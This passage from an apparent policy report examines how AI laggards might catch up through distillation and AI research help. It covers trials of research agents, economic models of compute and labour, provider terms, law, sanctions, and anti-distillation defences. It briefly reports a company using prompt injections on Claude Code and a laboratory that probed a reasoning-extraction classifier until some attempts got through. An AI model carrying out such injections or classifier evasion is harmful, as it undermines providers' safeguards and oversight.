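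Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny datasets and gave up on them within ten hours. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for faults that the human reviewers later found too. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

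Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of open questions like these, rather than improving a score that a program can check. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

For a laggard, that uncertainty matters more than the rejections. A company reproducing a known method already knows that the method works and often what score to aim for, so it can leave much of the work to an agent that is good at engineering but poor at choosing problems. AI does best on such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that outperformed human experts at optimising models about as capable as GPT-2. The leaders' recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) show similar results. According to *The Economics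 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Advice is therefore probably more useful for catching up than for finding something new, as distillation is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

The two leaders claim larger gains than the trials found. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI described how it uses AI in its own research and said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's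 *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that the company's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace.

OpenAI's definition fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw, since their agents also handled defined tasks well and open ones badly. Some of OpenAI's other claims are harder to check. In July it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this claim is missing from the 81-page system card. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that while OpenAI was promoting its progress, its chief scientist published a warning about the dangers of faster progress and called on AI companies to slow down.

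The public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, lets outsiders inspect part of the company's work. Epoch AI asked three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 changes made to it between April 2025 and June 2026. By these estimates, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they worked. The times are AI estimates, and Codex is a software product, not a research project.

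Anthropic says that Claude now writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic, which fits what He and colleagues saw at the software company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. The company also reports that Claude's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's test of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgement, but the two findings may be compatible, because an agent that makes good single decisions may still not drop a failing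 plan after two days.

Anthropic's most striking figure is that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa converted this into a gain in research. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and their code output has risen by a factor $M$, a standard economic model puts the gain in their total output at

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

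If half the time goes to coding, an eight-fold rise gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Kwa reduces this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code for the same job and may speed up unimportant code more than important code. He assumes AI helps only with code, which would make the figure too low. He also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

In April Anthropic estimated a much lower overall gain for itself, "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa thinks the two figures measure different things, because progress depends on compute as well as researchers. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a 2.5-fold gain for each researcher makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

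### The same help with a tenth of the compute

A laggard can buy many of the tools that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Whether that helps it catch up depends on how research labour and compute combine. In the simplest illustration, progress $P$ is the square root of research labour $L$ times compute $C$:

$$P = \sqrt{L \cdot C}$$

Suppose that the leader has $G$ times the laggard's compute and both have equally many researchers. If AI multiplies the leader's labour by $b_L$ and the laggard's by $b_P$, the leader progresses faster by a factor of

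$$\frac{P_L}{P_P} = \sqrt{G \cdot \frac{b_L}{b_P}}$$

With ten times the laggard's compute, the leader is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as fast when neither side has AI help. The ratio is the same if both get equal help, because $b_L$ and $b_P$ cancel out. To match the leader, the laggard would need ten times the leader's boost. If the leader's researchers became 2.5 times as productive, the laggard's would have to become 25 times as productive, far more than anybody reports. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a little more weight, which lowers the required ratio of boosts from 10 to about 6.6.

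The laggard may well get somewhat more out of the same tool, because it does more copying and less invention. If AI can speed up 70 percent of the laggard's research work and 50 percent of the leader's, and raises output on that work eight-fold, Kwa's formula gives the laggard a 4.3-fold gain and the leader a 2.8-fold one. The laggard's boost would then be 1.5 times the leader's, but it needs to be ten times as large.

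AI help can shorten the lag in months even if it helps leaders and laggards equally. In the earlier example, the leader had ten times the compute, both sides' algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and the lag was about 10 months. If AI made algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast, the yearly algorithmic gain would be about 6-fold and the lag about 8 months. The 3-fold figure may already include some of this effect, since developers had coding assistants before 2026.

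The square-root formula also assumes that labour can partly replace compute, and nobody has established how far it can. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips was inconclusive. The answer decides who gains more from equal help. A more general formula is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

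where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is high when labour can easily replace compute. The square-root formula is the case where $\sigma$ is 1. The table shows how many times as fast the leader progresses if it has ten times the compute and the same number of researchers. The leader's labour and compute both count as 1 at the start.

| Can labour replace compute? | $\sigma$ | Leader's advantage without AI | Leader's advantage when both get a 2.5-fold boost |
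|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 0.5 | 5.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Partly (square root) | 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Fairly easily | 2 | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |

If labour can hardly replace compute, the same tool speeds up the leader by 43 percent and the laggard by 6 percent, because the laggard's researchers finish their code sooner and then wait for chips. If labour replaces compute easily, the same tool narrows the gap, because the laggard's scarcity of chips matters less. Large-scale experiments look more like the first case, while tidying data or reproducing a published method on a small model looks more like the second.

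Better algorithms may also be worth more to a company with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case they illustrate, an algorithm helps only as far as a company has the training compute to use it. A laggard with perfect algorithms but a tenth of the compute of an equally well-informed leader would then reach a hundredth of the leader's level, instead of a tenth. They add that the bias towards large runs may exist only because developers were scaling up and looked for algorithms that suited large runs. Developers short of chips may find methods that suit small ones.

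### Unreleased models and more agents

Leaders can get better help from AI than laggards because they can use their own unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough way to estimate this advantage. In the survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported a 4-fold productivity gain from Claude. Over the same period, starting with the release of Claude Code in February 2025, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This works out to about 9 percent more research productivity per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely an overestimate, so 9 percent is probably too high as well.

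Suppose a leader has an unreleased model 3 points above the best public one, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. At 9 percent per point, its researchers would be about 30 percent more productive than a laggard's researchers using the public model. By the square-root formula, that raises the leader's speed advantage only from 3.2 to 3.6 times, so for now its extra compute matters far more than its better assistant.

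This could change as agents take over more of the research. An agent also needs chips to run on, so a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents. Cunningham and colleagues express the number of effective AI researchers $N$ through the compute $K$ that a company spends running agents and the capability of its model. With the model's index score written as $x$, this is

$$N = K\,e^{\gamma x}$$

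where $\gamma$ measures how far a better model can replace more copies of a weaker one. They derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for $\gamma$ from older studies. A lead of 3 points would then be worth 1.6 to 2.5 times as many agents.

The table applies the square-root formula to five situations, always with a tenfold gap in compute. In the last two rows, each company uses the same share of its compute to run agents.

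| Situation | How many times as fast the leader progresses |
|---|---|
| Only the laggard gets help, a 2.5-fold boost | 2.0 |
| Both get the same help | 3.2 |
| Both get help, and the leader's model is 3 points better | 3.6 |
| Agents do nearly all the research with the same model | 10 |
| Agents do nearly all the research, and the leader's model is 3 points better | 12.5 to 15.7 |

Compute matters more once agents do the research, because it runs the agents as well as the experiments. OpenAI seems to be moving toward agent-run research. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, which may still be small.

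A laggard can avoid part of this disadvantage by renting agents through a leader's API. The agents run on the leader's chips, so the laggard needs money instead of its own hardware to run them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested used less than half of their $3,000 budgets, and even a small company could pay for many such runs. But the laggard pays the sale price, while a leader runs its agents at cost. The laggard would still have to run the agents' experiments on its own chips.

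The largest question is whether AI help compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if one additional index point made research at least 15 percent more productive. The present figure is about 9 percent. At that rate, a better assistant gives the leader an advantage that doesn't grow by itself. Above 15 percent, a leader with a small private lead could pull away from a laggard even if the ratio of their compute stayed the same.

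Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising, but they describe the calculation as very rough. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration" and that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part. The calculation also treats all AI research as one activity. If AI mainly speeds up easily checked work, progress could come in a spurt and then stall until the other work is done. During that pause, a laggard would have time to catch up by copying the results.

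### What a laggard would lose without a leader's advice

MiniMax is the clearest case of a laggard using a leader's model for its own work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the company used Claude Code to generate and refine internal code, and used prompt injections (planted text meant to override a model's instructions) to try to make the tool act as a MiniMax product. MiniMax evidently found the tool useful, but nobody has published how much faster the company worked with it, so this case can't replace a trial.

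If leaders cut off such a company, it could still write code with an open-weight model or its own. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. At 9 percent per point, researchers would be about a third less productive with Kimi K3 than with Claude. By the square-root formula, their company would progress about a fifth more slowly. Both figures are probably too high because they depend on the doubtful 4-fold gain from Anthropic's survey.

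The loss would be larger for work at which the open model often fails. An index score averages many tests, and GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's private software-translation test suggests that the gap on long programming jobs can be larger than the gap in general scores. That gap would matter to a laggard that writes much of its own training software, but hardly to one that mainly waits for chips, because a better adviser would only help it prepare experiments that it can't yet run.

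## Terms of service, law and enforcement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. A provider that catches a rival doing so can close the rival's account, but winning damages or a court order is much harder. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford found that no model developer had yet sought either.

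### What the contracts forbid

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. The business also may not help anyone else do so, which would cover the resellers who supplied Chinese developers with accounts.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar individual users from using the model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from collecting answers automatically. The May 2025 version of its business agreement allowed two exceptions. A customer may train models that sort or classify data, provided it doesn't distribute or sell those models, and it may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

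Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online contracts, still listed this ban in its *Gemini API Terms of Service* in May 2026. Google's general terms look broader. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service*, they forbid using Google's AI output to develop machine-learning models, without defining precisely which output counts. xAI also bans training competing models, although Musk testified that his company had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

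Developers of open-weight models usually allow more. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using the models' output to improve other language models. Meta allowed this with Llama 3.1, in July 2024, but anybody who distributes the resulting model must start its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed "distillation for training other LLMs".

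The table applies the wording of four sets of terms to four uses. No court has ruled on these readings.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI (business) | Google (Gemini API) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a rival chatbot on the model's answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Training a private tool that sorts emails | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Debugging the training code of a rival model | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
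| Training on answers that strangers posted online | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Allowed |

OpenAI's agreement leaves a large gap because it defines output as the response to a customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. A company that trains on ChatGPT conversations it finds on the web is therefore not using "output" in the contract's sense, even if it is an OpenAI customer. Developers who publish training data rely on a related argument. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford argues that because OpenAI gives users ownership of their output, they can publish it under an open licence and OpenAI's restrictions don't carry over. The Berkeley researchers who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 got their data from conversations that users had posted.

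### "Competing" and research advice

None of these contracts defines "competing" precisely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell general-purpose models, so nearly any other general-purpose model competes with theirs. Anthropic's wording also covers products. Cursor's programming tool competes with Claude Code, yet Anthropic has long sold Cursor access to Claude. In practice the provider decides who counts as a competitor. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" has broken the rule, and it may end any contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

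Research advice is probably covered too. Anthropic and Google restrict what customers may use their services for, and fixing a rival model's training code helps develop a competitor even if no text from Claude or Gemini enters a training set. OpenAI restricts the use of output, which includes code, so a rival that trains its model with a program ChatGPT wrote is using output to develop a competitor.

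Anthropic has already applied its ban to advice. Wired reported in August 2025 that the company had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude, citing the use of Claude Code by OpenAI's technical staff. It still let OpenAI query Claude for benchmarking and safety comparisons. Anthropic could enforce the ban because OpenAI was a known customer. A small laggard asking for help with a bug from an ordinary account is much harder to identify, so the ban on advice mainly affects large rivals and companies that choose to obey it.

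### Copyright and trade secrets

A provider needs a legal claim to get any remedy beyond closing a distiller's account, and copyright offers almost no basis for one. Sokhansanj explains that distillation doesn't copy a model's software, and that under US law an AI system can't be an author, so its output is protected only where a person contributed enough. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, but a breach doesn't give Anthropic rights in output that was never protected. Sokhansanj also rules out patent claims, because a distiller doesn't use a patented method just by reading a model's answers.

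Henderson and Lemley think the lack of copyright also weakens the contracts. Federal copyright law can override state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright, and a contract that forbids copying unprotected text comes close to doing that. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law blocked a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for taking song transcriptions from its pages against its terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing to fare even worse in court than bans on harmful uses.

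Trade secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anybody with an account can read a model's ordinary answers, so it is hard to call them secret. The best precedent for a provider is *Compulife v. Newman*, where a competitor scraped large numbers of life insurance quotes from a public website. Any visitor could see a single quote, but the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit let the claim proceed because the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten the company's business. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal something about its model that no ordinary customer would learn. Sokhansanj doubts that the precedent extends that far, since Compulife had a proprietary database and also accused the defendants of copying its code.

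He would see the matter differently if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, records of agents' work or token probabilities, but in July he saw no evidence of this. The evidence has since shifted somewhat. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and it attributes part of that campaign to people with ties to Moonshot. A company that hides its reasoning traces has at least tried to keep them secret, but OpenAI would still have to show that the people it blamed obtained real traces, and that a court should treat text produced on request as a secret.

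### Contract damages and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, because a distiller that opens an account agrees to the terms. What it is worth depends on the damages. Let $c$ be what a rival pays for the answers, $p$ the chance that the provider identifies the rival and wins, and $D$ the damages. Copying pays off if its benefit $B$ exceeds the expected cost:

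$$B > c + pD$$

Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a rival bought all its answers within a year, $D$ is no larger than $c$, so even a rival sure to lose in court would pay at most twice the price of the answers. By the earlier estimate, MiniMax's answers from Claude would have cost $1 million to $3 million, and twice that is less than 1 percent of its annualised revenue. But the limit applies only as far as the law allows. California, whose law governs most of these contracts, doesn't let people contract out of liability for their own fraud, so the limit might not protect a rival that opened accounts under false names.

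OpenAI's business agreement is tougher, because a customer that breaks the rule against competing models can owe lost profits, and wilful misconduct removes the limit on damages. But OpenAI would have to prove how much of a rival's revenue came from its models' answers, and nobody has managed to measure how much those answers improve a rival's model.

Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, so even a successful claim might produce no public ruling, though they can still ask a court to order an end to the misuse. The provider also has to find the right defendant. When a reseller opens the accounts, the developer that trains on the answers may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

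The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see that information, whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the answers has broken a contract but probably has not violated the Act.

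A distiller that comes back after a ban is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's credentials. Anthropic's reports of banned users returning through new fraudulent accounts resemble that case more than Van Buren's. The match isn't exact, because Cuomo's defendants took protected records, while a distiller receives new answers to its own questions.

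Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours punishing the copiers, also finds the hacking law a better fit than trade secret law. But it expects criminal charges against people in China to be hard to enforce under either law, and prefers sanctions.

### Companies that lose access

For now, the penalty providers use in practice is to withdraw the service. Anthropic extended this to whole groups of companies in September 2025. It had already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule excludes any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever that business operates. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons.

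An ownership rule works only on companies that are truthful about who they are. Some Chinese subsidiaries presumably lost their legitimate accounts because of it, but the operators that Anthropic links to Alibaba still opened thousands of fraudulent ones the following spring. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That is more than ten times its February count. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but closing accounts and naming those responsible evidently hadn't ended the practice.

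OpenAI has used the same power against an American customer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), it said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, so the acquisition made Cursor part of a direct rival. A company that depends on a leader's model can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

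The effect of withdrawal also depends on other providers doing the same. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot as saying the company began distilling from Google's and Meta's models once Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect. If that is right, a laggard can switch to whichever strong model is least well guarded. Google's terms forbid the practice, as OpenAI's do, so the terms evidently didn't determine Moonshot's choice.

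### What Washington had done by December 2026

In the White House memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios condemned "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" but called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, as Sokhansanj recounts. Later officials have mostly kept to this distinction. The White House also suggested sharing information about such campaigns with the companies. Companies that coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj proposes an explicit exemption that would let them warn each other about fraudulent accounts. An existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026, while Congress considered a longer extension.

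Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it and add the accused developers to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on that list, which the government usually refuses.

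*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and said that the government was finding watermarks of US models in Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

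No public sanction or Entity List action over distillation had followed by early December. The Commerce Department added the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed and six others to the list on 23 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the reason was concern that advanced chips were reaching China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

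Zhipu's history suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself stop the copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China modernise its military, yet the US agencies say that it distilled GPT and Claude models in 2026. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, but it doesn't stop the company from using models through a reseller's account that hides its identity. Just Security adds that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

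Just Security proposes escalating in three steps. The government would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If they carried on, the president would declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bar US cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the individuals and resellers involved. The last step would be full sanctions on the developers themselves. At each step the government would state what a company had to do to have the penalties lifted, such as closing its network of fraudulent accounts.

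Just Security lists Chinese retaliation among the risks, particularly limits on exports of rare earths, which the United States can't yet process in sufficient amounts. Fear of friction with China also apparently stopped the administration from taking even the mildest step in June. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or diplomacy than as a way to prevent distillation.

The newest proposal in Congress, the AI Cyber Defense Act, has no penalties. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing one. NIST would have to start consulting companies within 180 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*,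 but the bill sets no deadline for the guidance. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba as the countries the bill targets.

The definition of an attack may turn out to be the bill's most important part. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would have to separate an attack from the ordinary exchange among open models. A definition based on the use of another model's output would cover much of the industry's normal work. One based on fraudulent access would exclude that work, but it would also exclude a paying customer that trains a rival model under its own name.

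Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the current session ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Lau and colleagues describe additions to the annual defence bill, but these are about chips. Whitesides will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, so he could easily reintroduce his bill.

### Who obeys the bans

Providers rarely enforce their bans on distillation in court, so the bans have the most effect on companies that choose to follow them. An American startup with investors, lawyers and a reputation to protect has good reason not to train on Claude's answers, which means giving up the strongest teacher models. A competitor in Beijing that already uses false names has little to lose by breaking the ban, so it keeps using those models.

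The startup can learn from open-weight models instead. Thinking Machines Lab did so with its model Inkling, and Cursor built its own programming model on a base model from Moonshot. Moonshot's weights spared Cursor the cost of pretraining. Closed providers don't sell their weights to anyone, and answers from Claude could only have improved a model that Cursor already had.

Open-weight models are less capable, however. On private tests, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were six to eight months behind the leaders, and a student that learns from them starts from that level. Some of their skill may come from the closed models that the startup has agreed not to copy. If the US agencies are right about Moonshot, a company that trains on Kimi's answers is learning partly from Claude, indirectly and without breaking Anthropic's terms.

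Open licences can also carry conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. For most startups, that is a small burden compared with losing a supplier overnight, as Cursor could.

The bans therefore push law-abiding American companies towards Chinese models, which the US government would rather they avoided. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes one camp that wants to keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure and another, mostly software engineers, that has come to rely on them. A ban on Chinese models would remove this option too, unless American developers released equally strong open models.

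### The case for the bans

Leading AI companies spend billions on training and recover it through subscriptions and API fees, which works only if rivals can't cheaply offer the same abilities. Just Security argues that when Chinese developers extract those abilities and publish the results, American companies in effect subsidise the whole world market. So far this hasn't stopped the spending, as Anthropic's long-term computing commitments show. But Anthropic may be spending partly because it expects to keep its lead, and cheap copies could still reduce its return.

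Harrigan told CyberScoop that China may find it cheaper to stay 6 to 12 months behind for "5 to 10%" of the cost and then overtake when the American market falters, an outcome he fears more than lower returns. Chinese startups do spend less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends, but the most obvious reasons are a lack of revenue and US limits on chips rather than a decision to wait. A company that wanted to overtake would also need the chips, training environments and experimental results that it hadn't paid for earlier.

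On safety, Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of its teacher's ability while losing some of its restrictions. If the developer then publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and people could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons development. Just Security also points to dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Whitesides argues that each month of lead gives the United States time to build safeguards.

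The strength of this argument depends on how much ability distillation adds. Users can train the restrictions out of any open-weight model, so one built without a teacher would pose a similar danger if it were equally capable. A ban would delay the danger by a few weeks if distillation provides only a small part of the ability, but the delay could be valuable if distillation provides most of the ability in dangerous fields such as hacking. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate this, including whether attackers can already get the same help from existing open-weight models.

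### The case against

The most familiar objection to the bans is that the leaders learned from everybody else. They trained on text from the whole web, over which news organisations and artists are suing them, and built on published research and open-source software. Sokhansanj thinks it would be unfair to let them do this while stopping others from learning from their models. Supporters of the bans can answer that scraping a public page is different from lying about one's identity to buy a service. That is a good reason to punish the lying, but it doesn't explain why an honest customer shouldn't learn from an answer it paid for.

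Bans could also concentrate the industry further. Fedasiuk warns that if American developers made only models that nobody could distill, this would protect two or three companies at the expense of the others. Henderson and Lemley add that terms banning distillation discourage honest research and create something like copyright where the law deliberately grants none.

People who call mass copying theft want stronger laws. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress in May 2025 to make it a crime to distill a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. Sokhansanj replies that the provider still has its weights and code, and that if every breach of terms were theft, there would be no limit to what could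 be called theft. Jensen's proposal would also let private companies decide what the crime covers. Anthropic, for example, can change its terms with 30 days' notice, so it could widen the offence without a vote in Congress.

Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj both want the government to act against false identities, resold accounts and attempts to get around a ban, but to leave distillation itself legal. That approach avoids most of the harm to startups and researchers, and the hacking law already partly supports it. The approach would not stop a laggard from training on conversations posted online, learning from another developer's open-weight model or asking for research advice from an account in its own name.

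## Holding back reasoning, answers and whole models

Contracts and lawsuits do little against a laggard that hides its identity, so leaders have also changed what they sell. A leader can hide its model's reasoning and block customers who try to collect it, alter the answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or keep its strongest model off the market. Copiers and honest customers receive the same text, so each measure protects the leader's private lead by making the public model less useful to everyone.

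### Hiding the reasoning and blocking distillers

Anthropic's defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. According to The Tribune, the company restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to screen requests for attempts to extract the reasoning. It penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

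In October Anthropic claimed that these methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times quotes a more precise version, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A tenfold cut is 90 percent and a hundredfold cut is 99 percent, so the two figures are probably the same measurement. If so, the claim covers Claude's hidden reasoning but not its ordinary answers, which every customer still gets. Those answers can teach a lot, since in the experiment by Nie and colleagues a student model recovered nearly all of a school-mathematics skill from written answers that showed their working.

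Anthropic measured the result itself and calls the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it detects, so the defences would look better than they are if a distiller used a method it missed. Outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check the result. The range of 90 to 99 percent is also wide, since a 90 percent cut lets through ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut.

Even one percent of the exchanges in the largest campaign, Alibaba's, would make a useful training set. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about five times as many as Anthropic had reported in June. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns works out to roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The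 table applies that rate to Alibaba's count and to Moonshot's much smaller one from February.

| Campaign | Tokens collected | After a 90 percent cut | After a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 1,400 to 3,800 billion | 140 to 380 billion | 14 to 38 billion |
| Moonshot, as reported in February | 32 to 85 billion | 3 to 9 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 billion |

The fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contained about 6.4 billion tokens. If the defences cut the tokens each company collects by 99 percent, Alibaba would still get two to six times that amount, while Moonshot would get at most a seventh of it. The defences should therefore hurt small collectors more than large ones. These figures are rough because they treat the cut as applying to whole exchanges, when it probably applies only to the reasoning. With a 90 percent cut, Alibaba would also lose much less than 90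 percent of the benefit, since each further gain from distilled answers takes several times as much data as the last.

The classifier can also block honest customers' requests. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 percent and compares its robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons. If the rate applies to single requests, a programmer whose agent sends 1,000 requests a day could lose up to one a day on average. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests that it blocks.

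The Tribune reports that Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, an amount that fits the estimate for Alibaba alone. Hindustan Times put the possible loss at 5 to 7 percent of revenue.

Laboratories can sometimes still get around these restrictions. Anthropic describes resellers that save their customers' conversations with Claude without permission and sell them to laboratories. Real users wrote those requests, so a classifier is unlikely to flag them. One laboratory made more than 12,000 test attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but enough succeeded for it to start a larger campaign. Laboratories can also turn to other developers' models, and Anthropic says that model makers and the cloud platforms that resell their models have to act together.

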